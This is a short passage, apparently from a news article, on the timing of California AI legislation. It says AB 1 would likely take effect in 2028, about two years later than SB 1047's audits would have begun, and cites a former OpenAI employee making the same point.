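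The other drawback is delay. Legislators will consider AB 1 in 2027. If they pass it and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra signs it that autumn, it would normally take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 1047's audits would have begun. A former OpenAI employee similarly told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.
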